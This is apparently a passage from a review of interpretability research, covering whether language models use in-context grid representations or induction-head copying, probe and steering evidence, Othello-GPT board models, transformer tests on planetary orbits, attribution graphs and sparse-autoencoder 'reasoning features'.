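Removing 32 induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.40 but left the grid intact. Removing 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and destroyed the grid. Removing 32 other heads chosen at random reduced accuracy only to about 0.85.

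The first of these results is the most informative. The model lost most of its advantage over guessing even though it still had a recognisable grid, so the grid isn't enough for good predictions. Removing previous-token heads doesn't show whether the model uses the grid or an induction circuit, because it eliminates the grid and half of the circuit, and accuracy should fall under either account.

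Even the first result does not rule out a role for the grid. Accuracy was 0.40, about twice chance, and it continued to rise as the list got longer. The remaining heads may have done some weaker copying, or the grid may have helped a little. The 32 heads may also have included some that normally read the grid.

Arditi doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the list, so mixing should produce the grid early. Each average covers a window of recent words, and the window stops growing once the list is long enough, so later averages don't cover more occurrences than earlier ones. The mixing formula is much simpler than a real attention head, which transforms the information it copies and can carry only part of it. Arditi tested only the 4 by 4 grid, where copying is enough to solve the task.

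Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the grid instead of the heads. Ransome found three directions that captured most of the grid across ten walks with the same layout and deleted them from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how the model predicts, though not all of it.

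Those three directions carry information that the model uses, but it may not use them as a map. If Arditi is right, they contain a mixture of each word and its neighbours. Induction heads use information about which word came before each position, and deleting the main directions of the mixture could remove some of it. Park and colleagues' result has a similar explanation, since moving a word's representation within the plane also changes which neighbours are mixed into it.

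Ransome anticipated part of this objection and combined the two kinds of removal. Deleting the grid lowered accuracy even after the two strongest previous-token heads were removed, which Ransome takes as a sign that the grid contributes something of its own. But many other heads do similar work and could have written into the same directions. With 32 previous-token heads removed, deleting the grid lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, which is close to chance.

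Ransome also writes that removing induction heads destroyed the grid in Arditi's experiment, but the grid survived, so Ransome's argument doesn't address the main evidence that the grid is a by-product. Another of Ransome's findings supports Arditi. When the same words had different places on the grid, the grid appeared in almost unrelated directions of activation space. Mixing predicts this, because changing a word's neighbours changes what its average contains.

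### Using the grid for something new

A person who knows the layout of a city can work out a route they have never walked. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use their grids in this way. They call a representation deployable in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and inert if it doesn't.

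The first experiment varied only where the random walk appeared. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. Four open models (three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B) did well in the first version but struggled in the second. Their representations mirrored the layout about equally well in both, so a less accurate representation doesn't explain the difference in performance.

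An induction circuit offers a simple explanation, although Lepori and colleagues didn't test it. When the model continues the walk directly, the current token is the last word of the walk, and the circuit can look up what followed that word earlier. In the second version, formatting tokens come between the walk and the answer, so the current token is a formatting token, and looking up what followed it earlier would not give a neighbour. A model that tracked its position on a map should still be able to use that position a few tokens later.

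The second experiment required the models to use the grid's layout. After a random walk, they saw examples of a rule that linked each word to the word two places below it on the grid, and then had to apply the rule to a new word. The walk never steps directly between two such words, so copying a step from it can't give the answer. The models got about 40% right on the 4 by 4 grid. They also got about 40% with a rule that linked each word to the one directly below it. Picking any neighbour seen in the walk would give 33% on that rule.

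A model could get close to the 40% on the two-step rule without a map. The prompt's six examples used twelve of the sixteen words, and the question used a thirteenth. That left three words, one of which was the answer, so a model that picked one of these at random would be right a third of the time. Nobody has checked whether the models did this.

The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some got more than 75% right on the 4 by 4 grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. The same words also had less grid-like representations in the examples than in the walk. Neighbour mixing would also have this effect, because the word before each one in the examples is no longer its neighbour on the grid.

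Lepori and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to four reasoning models from 2025, two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. These did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the problems almost perfectly when given the coordinates, and could often say that a walk came from a 4 by 4 grid. So a model may be able to describe a layout but not use it reliably. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' internals, and newer models may do better.

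### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B simultaneously copies earlier steps and infers the overall layout. They mixed walks on a 4 by 4 grid with walks on a ring of sixteen words, in stretches of 100 words. In one version the grid and the ring used the same words in different arrangements.

When each graph supplied about half of the text, PCA recovered both, in what the researchers describe as separate directions at right angles to each other. They argue that an induction circuit would instead have produced "a single blended representation". But neighbour mixing can also produce two recoverable graphs. If half of a word's occurrences follow a neighbour on the first graph and half follow a neighbour on the second, its average becomes

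ẽᵢ = eᵢ + ½(average of its neighbours on graph 1) + ½(average of its neighbours on graph 2)

Two rings make the calculation exact. Put sixteen words on a ring, then form a second ring by linking each word to the words three places away on the first. Start again from vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Mixing then multiplies the coordinates that place the words around the first ring by

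1 + ½ cos 22.5° + ½ cos 67.5° ≈ 1.65

and those that place them around the second ring by

1 + ½ cos 22.5° − ½ cos 67.5° ≈ 1.27

PCA subtracts the average common to all the words. Mixing multiplies every other pattern by at most 1. The first two principal components therefore show the first ring, and the next two show the second ring at right angles to it. Although each word's representation is a single blend, both rings can be recovered from the sixteen words together.

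Some pairs of graphs separate less cleanly. If the second ring links words seven places apart, for example, the first two principal components show neither ring accurately. A grid and a ring should separate approximately when words that are close on one are scattered on the other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues have not measured how closely the model's principal components match those of either graph, so we can't tell from their plots whether the layout is inferred or results from mixing.

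Their energy measure doesn't support their interpretation either. They divide the Dirichlet energy by the spread of the representations, so a lower value means a closer match to the graph. On a ring of sixteen words, unrelated vectors of equal length would score about 1.07, and one full step of neighbour mixing would lower this to 0.40. If the model gradually works out the ring, the value should fall as the list gets longer, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828. They report an uncertainty of 0.076 for the second figure, so the rise may be noise, but there is no sign of a fall.

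They also found that the model took longer to learn the grid when more of the text came from the ring, and they argue that copying can't explain this. But a model that only copied would also take longer, because text that is half from the ring has to be about twice as long to contain the same number of steps on the grid.

The interventions are better evidence. The researchers took pairs of prompts, one for each graph, that ended in the same word. They measured how much the model favoured that word's neighbours on one graph over its neighbours on the other. They then patched the activations at the last position from one run into the other. This moved the preference 60% of the way towards its value in the source run at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30.

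The model has 32 layers, so by layer 30 the activations at the last position contain nearly everything that determines the next word. Replacing them would transfer the preference whether it came from a map or from copying. The researchers therefore looked separately at links that had never occurred in the prompt receiving the patch. Patching at layer 16 did not make the model favour the neighbours joined by these links, but by layer 30 it clearly did. However, the prompt that supplied the activations was a 1,400-word walk on a graph with at most 24 links, so it almost certainly included those links. An induction circuit could have retrieved the neighbours in that run, and the patch would then have carried them over.

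To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average activations on ring prompts from those on grid prompts and added five times the difference to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and one computed with shuffled labels had almost no effect. Subtracting the difference moved the preference the other way. So the model has a direction that distinguishes the two graphs and affects what it predicts.

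A model can represent which graph is in use without containing a map of it. The steering was in layers 20 to 28, where the direction could summarise which words the induction heads had already retrieved. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found it much harder to steer the model towards specific links that the prompt hadn't shown. They accept that copying remains important, and their experiments are compatible with a second mechanism but don't require one.

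A better test would use links that a walk has missed by chance. In a short walk on a large grid, some neighbouring words will never appear next to each other. A model that has inferred the grid should still give these words more probability than words that are far apart, while a model that only copies would have no basis for doing so. If deleting the grid from the activations removed that difference, it would show that the model uses the grid to make its predictions.

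### Verdicts that don't reach the answer

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's activations even when the model's own answers are wrong or no better than guessing. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems that each asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, and half contained a small change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time.

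Given a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, a linear probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers always tested the probe on logical structures it had not been trained on. Some of the signal may have come from surface features, because scoring conclusions by how many words they shared with the premises reached 76%. But the probe still reached 90% when the invalid conclusions were made by rearranging the words of valid ones.

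It would be natural to conclude that the model had worked out the answer and then ignored it. Villuri and colleagues checked this by comparing the logits of the two possible answers:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero, and m was above zero for all 1,200 problems. But m was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time, so most of the information in the activations reached the output. It didn't change the answer because the model had a strong bias towards "YES".

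The researchers then moved the threshold, counting the answer as "YES" only if m was above a value they had chosen using other logical structures. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any change to the model. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly because the examples removed the bias and largely preserved the ranking. An experimenter who counts only changed answers could therefore miss a real influence on the output. Some structure that looks unused may have an effect too small to change the chosen word.

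This doesn't explain every such gap. In another task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether a statement about the final position was true. For short paths, the probe ranked true statements above false ones 70% of the time, but m did so only 59% of the time, so some of the information never reached the output. For long paths, both were close to guessing, so the model held little hidden information about the answer.

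Larger models can have the same bias. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every question in one set, although a probe could read the right answers almost perfectly.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) covers Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. A probe could read the relevant property almost perfectly from the first of these points onward, but steering a model along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage.

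A probe may find a direction that goes along with the property but isn't the one the model uses, so failing to steer along it doesn't prove that the property is unused. The probe may also be measuring something else. Ayal Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

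s₁ = T, and s₂ = T + ½N

Every review that praises the service gets at least 1 on the second score, and every review that criticises it gets at most ½. Both scores therefore separate the reviews perfectly, but the second also depends on the food. Klein found the same problem in real probes trained on reviews in which opinions of food and service usually agreed. Among Qwen2.5-7B probes of about equal accuracy, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the difference between its scores for good and bad service. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated greatly reduced the effect.

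*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that different types of reasoning occupied separate regions of a model's activation space, but traced the separation to the format of the tasks. Steering between the regions changed the model's behaviour no more than steering in random directions did.

Causal tests can show that a model uses its representation of logical validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* found directions for whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is believable, and the two were closely aligned. Steering along the believability direction changed the models' judgements of validity, and steering along the validity direction changed their judgements of believability. Models with closer alignment tended to confuse validity and believability more. This overlap leads the models to accept invalid arguments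 with believable conclusions.

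## Whether models of game boards and orbits carry over to new tasks

A world model is an internal encoding of the state of a situation that a network uses to produce its output. The network may use this model for only one task. For example, a network that learned to predict moves in a game may have a model of the board that works only for predicting moves.

Researchers have studied this question mostly in small networks trained on the board game Othello or on the orbits of planets, where the researchers know the true state at every step.

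### A board read from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some computation.

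*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token, such as "E3", and nothing in the input showed that the tokens stood for squares on a board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been replaying memorised games.

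The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the error of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on only 1.7%.

To find out whether the network used this board, they changed its activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They repeated the change in each later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the old board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked just as well on boards that legal play can never reach, so the network can't have stored the moves that follow those boards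 from games in its training data.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black, white or empty. "Mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. The rules are the same for both players, so the network needs to represent whose disc it is, whatever its colour. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. To identify a black disc, a probe would therefore have to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum of the two can't do.

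This made the board much easier to edit. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square was enough to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the network then made 0.10 errors per position. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and the network then made 0.02 errors per position.

Much of a board can be predicted without working out which discs changed colour, so a probe's high accuracy should be compared with a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses predictions from a board on which no disc ever flips as that baseline. By this standard too, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probes classify discs as "mine" or "yours".

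A network can also encode the board without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A version with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full network, where they were right on 91% of squares. But editing the encoded board didn't change the moves of the one-layer networks as it should have, though it did for a network with four layers and one head. In the full network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although the probes were close to their most accurate there.

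So a network can play legally most of the time without using the board it encodes. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, even the full network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the encoded board still changed the network's moves in late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and simpler rules.

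### A board computed by local rules

None of this shows how the network works out the board. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need up to 60 layers to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight. Transformers track shuffled objects by combining the shuffles in pairs, but this method doesn't obviously help with Othello, because the discs that a move flips depend on the current board, whereas a shuffle does the same thing whatever the current order.

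Researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that the model most likely combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one neuron activates when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the player who has just moved is now the opponent. The rule is often right, but it doesn't take the colours of the discs into account, and later layers correct its errors. It also applies only to those squares, so the same situation one row down needs another rule.

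They found more than 600 similar neurons for choosing moves, each responding to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Removing such a neuron in the middle layers typically lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points, which is expected if many neurons contribute to each prediction. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a more compact method.

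This "bag of heuristics" is compatible with a world model, though some people took it as evidence against one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding two stages, in which the network updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. The world model is what the network represents between these stages, and the heuristics are how it computes the board and then the moves. Many local rules could together produce an accurate board, and the network could use that board just as it would use one computed by a single general method.

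However, the method affects how far the model extends. A general rule for flipping discs would work on every square, even in positions that almost never occur. A language model has to learn local rules separately for each part of the board, and those rules are only as good as the training games that covered that part. The rules that language models use to add numbers are often more general, since a rule about last digits holds for numbers of any size.

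### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on Othello games twice, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ordinary text. When trained on all 20 million games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. The pretrained models usually did worse than those trained from scratch, so knowledge of language was little help with the game.

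The researchers then looked for a linear map from one model's representations to another's, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This makes it unlikely that the original result was peculiar to one network. But similarity doesn't show that a model uses the features. And because all seven models had been trained specifically on Othello, the experiment doesn't show that a language model would form such a board from ordinary text.

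The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates between 3% and 6% even after training on all the random games. If each move had the single-move error rate, both would be legal more than 99.8% of the time, so something about producing a pair caused extra errors. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that the models struggle to plan ahead.

A network can use the same internal representation of the board for games with different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant. In one variant only the outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another the trapped discs disappear. The researchers edited a network's representation of the board in one game using directions from probes trained on the other, and the edits worked almost as well as those using the game's own probes.

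A third variant kept the ordinary rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares. The directions for the two games then had almost nothing in common, but the network had learned the same structure for both, since a single rotation of activation space aligned them. The rotation raised their average similarity from 0.03 to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure.

This is good evidence that a board representation isn't tied to particular tokens or to one set of rules. However, each network had trained on 20 million games of both kinds. The experiment shows that a network can use the same board representation for tasks it learns together, but not that it can reuse the representation for a task introduced later.

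### Teaching a network something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an inductive bias probe. The probe examines how a network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples, without looking inside the network. If a network represents Othello in terms of board positions, it should also use those positions when it learns new tasks about Othello.

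The researchers choose a supposed world, such as the set of possible Othello boards, and work out which state each input leads to. They then give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs. They do this 100 times with different labels and compare the copies' answers on other inputs. The examples may not include the state in question, so there is often no correct answer, but two lists of moves that lead to the same board should always get the same answer.

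If m is a fine-tuned copy, and x and x′ are two inputs, the two measures are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for inputs in different states

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answers for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs that lead to different states. Suppose the move lists X₁ and X₂ lead to one board, and Y₁ and Y₂ lead to another. Each cell below contains four digits, one answer from each of four fine-tuned copies of the network.

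| Network | X₁ | X₂ | Y₁ | Y₂ | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the boards | 0110 | 0110 | 0011 | 0011 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Splits board X | 0110 | 0101 | 0011 | 0011 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Merges the boards | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 | 1 | 0 |

The network that splits board X gives X₁ and X₂ the same answer in two of the four copies and gives Y₁ and Y₂ the same answer in all four, so its R-IB is 0.75. The network that merges the boards has a perfect R-IB, so the test also needs D-IB. A network that follows the boards exactly has a D-IB of only 0.5 in this example, because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

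The first test used a simple world, in which a token moves left or right along a line or stays where it is. Networks did well when the line had only two positions, but their scores fell as it got longer. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

On Othello, a transformer that predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights and learned only the new labels scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game hadn't made the transformer any better at treating identical boards alike, and had made it worse at telling different ones apart. Other types of network did become more consistent about identical boards after learning the game.

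Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The transformer also distinguished boards less well if they had the same legal moves, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

This grouping makes sense for a network trained only to predict legal moves, but it explains little of the low score. The score for boards with different legal moves is almost the same as the score for all boards, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare. The network also confused boards that any player would need to tell apart.

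A low D-IB is weak evidence against a board representation. A network that encodes the board square by square, but is trained on only 100 labelled examples, may still give the same label to two boards that differ by a few discs. The low R-IB is harder to dismiss, because a network that relied only on the board would always treat identical boards alike. The fine-tuned copies must have used something else, such as the order of the moves. However, the test used only 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves that end in the same board, so it covers only the early part of the game.

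### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

The researchers' best-known experiment uses planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

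They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

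F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that had direct access to the masses and distances gave predictions from which the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

The five formulas show that the fine-tuned transformer didn't apply Newton's law, but they don't show that it had five laws of its own. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. However, all five formulas describe the same network's predictions on different random samples. If those predictions follow no simple law, the search will still return some formula, and a different sample may well produce a different one.

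Another problem is that a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, because a light planet accelerates at GM/r², where M is the mass of the star. The force depends on the planet's mass, so it cannot be worked out from the positions alone. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. One value would be enough to fix the unknown constant, because only the distance changes within an orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, but the formula was still wrong.

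In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the network failed and attribute the failure to how positions were encoded in its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. These tokens start with random embeddings, so the network initially has no information about which positions are close together. In the trained network, a linear probe explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit plotted from the embeddings appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

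Liu and colleagues improved the predictions by training transformers on the coordinates as plain numbers and adding noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. When the networks were given the previous 100 positions, linear probes could decode the shape of the ellipse from their activations almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. The reverse was true when the networks were given only two positions.

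The equations of motion explain why. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration. The two known positions supply everything except a, so a network with only those positions has to work out the acceleration to predict well. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, and this predicted orbits more accurately.

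So the same design can learn either Kepler's model or Newton's, depending on how much of the past it is given. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses would do badly on a test for Newton's forces even though its model of the orbit was correct. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires the researcher to choose which world to test for. Kepler's model is less general than Newton's because it doesn't cover cases such as three bodies that all pull on each other.

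The reply's evidence is limited to linear probes, with no interventions to test whether the networks used the forces or the ellipses. The star's pull was also the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Nobody has tested whether the network that represented forces could apply them to a new kind of problem.

Networks that learn to control things can also succeed without an accurate internal model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that such networks could balance poles and swing pendulums even though their internal predictions of what would happen next were inaccurate.

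### Whether fine-tuning tests knowledge or learning

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a poor result may mean that the network had no general model, or that fine-tuning failed to use it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows how much the training can matter. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network never saw the cities' coordinates, but its activations formed a recognisable map of the world.

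Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. Training on angles also made the network considerably better at the other kinds of question about the new cities, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances. The network had the same map at the start of both experiments, so a failure to generalise after fine-tuning doesn't show that there was no map. The training may not have added the new cities to the map. Park also says the map may be more fragmented than it looks.

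The Othello networks did better on more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to judge whether there were more black or white discs on the board, whether black had more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black had more discs along the edge. A transformer that had learned to predict moves got 96% right on the first task, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights, and it also did better on the other two. Some of what a network learns from predicting moves therefore carries over to questions about the board, although it did not help with the random labels.

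Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on their probe also did better on these three tasks. They combine the probe's two measures as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report this score's correlations with accuracy without saying whether they are positive or negative. The correlations calculated from their published figures for the ten networks, five trained on the game and five not, match in size but are negative (−0.96 for the question about the edge). Networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse, a pattern largely due to one untrained recurrent network with an extreme score. Higher R-IB alone does go with better results, but the combined score does not support the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will transfer.

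These networks are all small, and each was trained on a single kind of data. A large language model is trained on physics textbooks as well as descriptions of orbits, and might connect the two. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit experiment on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a star, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

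These models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models first had to recognise what the numbers were. That is a fair test of whether a model applies what it knows without a hint. However, a model may also have guessed the law and then made mistakes while doing hundreds of calculations without software. Asking each model which formula it had used, and then calculating the forces from that formula with ordinary software, would help to distinguish calculation mistakes from a failure to recognise the law.

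## What inspecting a network can show about "it just knows the patterns"

An experiment counts against the claim that a model "just knows the patterns" only if the claim predicts a different result. The claim may mean that the model replays stored text, relies on surface cues, or merely learned everything from data. The first two readings make predictions that can be compared with those of structured computation, in which the model works out intermediate results and uses them.

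| Test | Stored text | Surface cues | Structured computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | Wrong, except by luck | Right when familiar cues point to the right answer, wrong when they don't | Right wherever the method applies |
| Swapping an intermediate representation | No intermediate to swap, so no predictable change | Answer moves towards whatever goes with the new representation | Answer becomes the one that follows from the new value |
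| Removing a circuit | Particular passages are lost | Answers that relied on one cue are lost | One kind of step fails in every problem that needs it |
| Changing irrelevant wording | Wrong once the match breaks | Changes if the new words carry other cues | Unchanged |
| Moving to a new task | No benefit | Benefit only where the same cues work | Benefit if the task can use the same representation |

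Some of these tests are less decisive than they look. Removing a circuit could lower accuracy under any of the three accounts, so the useful evidence is which problems the model can no longer solve. A model may also fail a new task only because fine-tuning didn't make use of a representation the network has, as happened with the invented Atlantic cities.

The swap is the most specific test. In the Dallas experiment it ruled out replay of a stored sentence, but the model could still have produced "Sacramento" by associating it with "California" and "capital". Swapping in Illinois would test this surface-cue explanation more strictly, because the city most associated with Illinois is Chicago, while its capital is Springfield. If "Illinois" and "capital" together count as a cue for Springfield, the cue is a state plus a relation. Using it then amounts to looking up the capital of a state the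 model has already identified, so the two accounts describe the same process.

A network can also fit different columns on different problems, or on different parts of one problem. For example, the transformers that tracked a light switch probably counted the flips but had stored which counts were odd. The tests are therefore more reliable for classifying answers than models.

The table has no column for the reading that the model learned everything from data, because anything an inspection might find would have come from training. That reading is testable only if it includes a limit, for example that a model can't generalize beyond its data. It then predicts failures on unseen inputs, and the table already includes those predictions.

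### What an attribution graph leaves out

The most detailed evidence from a commercial model comes from attribution graphs, which describe a substitute for the model. The substitute's sparse features don't reproduce the original activations exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues add uninterpretable "error nodes" to make up the difference. The substitute also copies its attention patterns from the original model's run, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last word of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

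The corrections make the substitute network match the original on the prompt being studied, but it may produce the same output in a different way. The graph may therefore show a chain of effects that does not exist in the model, a problem the researchers call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They then prune the graphs, and describe the published diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

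The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The researchers' main safeguard was to label and group the features before measuring the effect of any intervention. Someone who has already seen the model answer "Sacramento" can too easily decide that the features responsible stand for California. They also tried to choose their case studies before running the validation experiments, which makes it less likely that they kept only the cases that worked. These precautions make a successful prediction harder to dismiss, although the graphs are still incomplete.

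### Features that seem to track reasoning

Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by finding sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on written reasoning than on ordinary text. But written reasoning has its own vocabulary, such as "wait" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words.

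They used 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, with six open models of up to 12 billion parameters. In each combination they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's favourite tokens into web text, for example three words scattered through a passage, and measured the change in the feature's activation:

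d = (mean with the tokens − mean without them) / standard deviation

A feature that tracked reasoning shouldn't respond to three stray words. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features did, with an effect size (d) of at least 0.2. This count is generous because 0.2 is a small effect and each feature was classified by its strongest response to several ways of inserting the words. In the fourteen combinations the paper covers most fully, 74% of the features responded at least weakly and 44% responded strongly (d of 0.8 or more).

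Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and write text that contained no reasoning but would activate the feature to at least half its usual maximum. Gemini also paraphrased reasoning passages, keeping their meaning, until the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. It had up to ten rounds for each feature. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

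The standard is strict because the search continues until it finds counterexamples or runs out of rounds. Putting features for familiar concepts through the same procedure would show how many of them pass. The steering results add little, because steering that strong can disrupt a network whatever the feature encodes. When the team added three of the features at twice their maximum activation, accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Removing the features would better test whether the model needs them.

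The researchers also suggest why autoencoders might favour cue words. Suppose a reasoning passage adds a cue of length 1 along a single direction, and a varied part of about the same length spread over 100 other directions. The sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets any coordinate smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The coordinates of the varied part are typically around 0.1, so most of them become zero, and only about 1% of its squared length remains.

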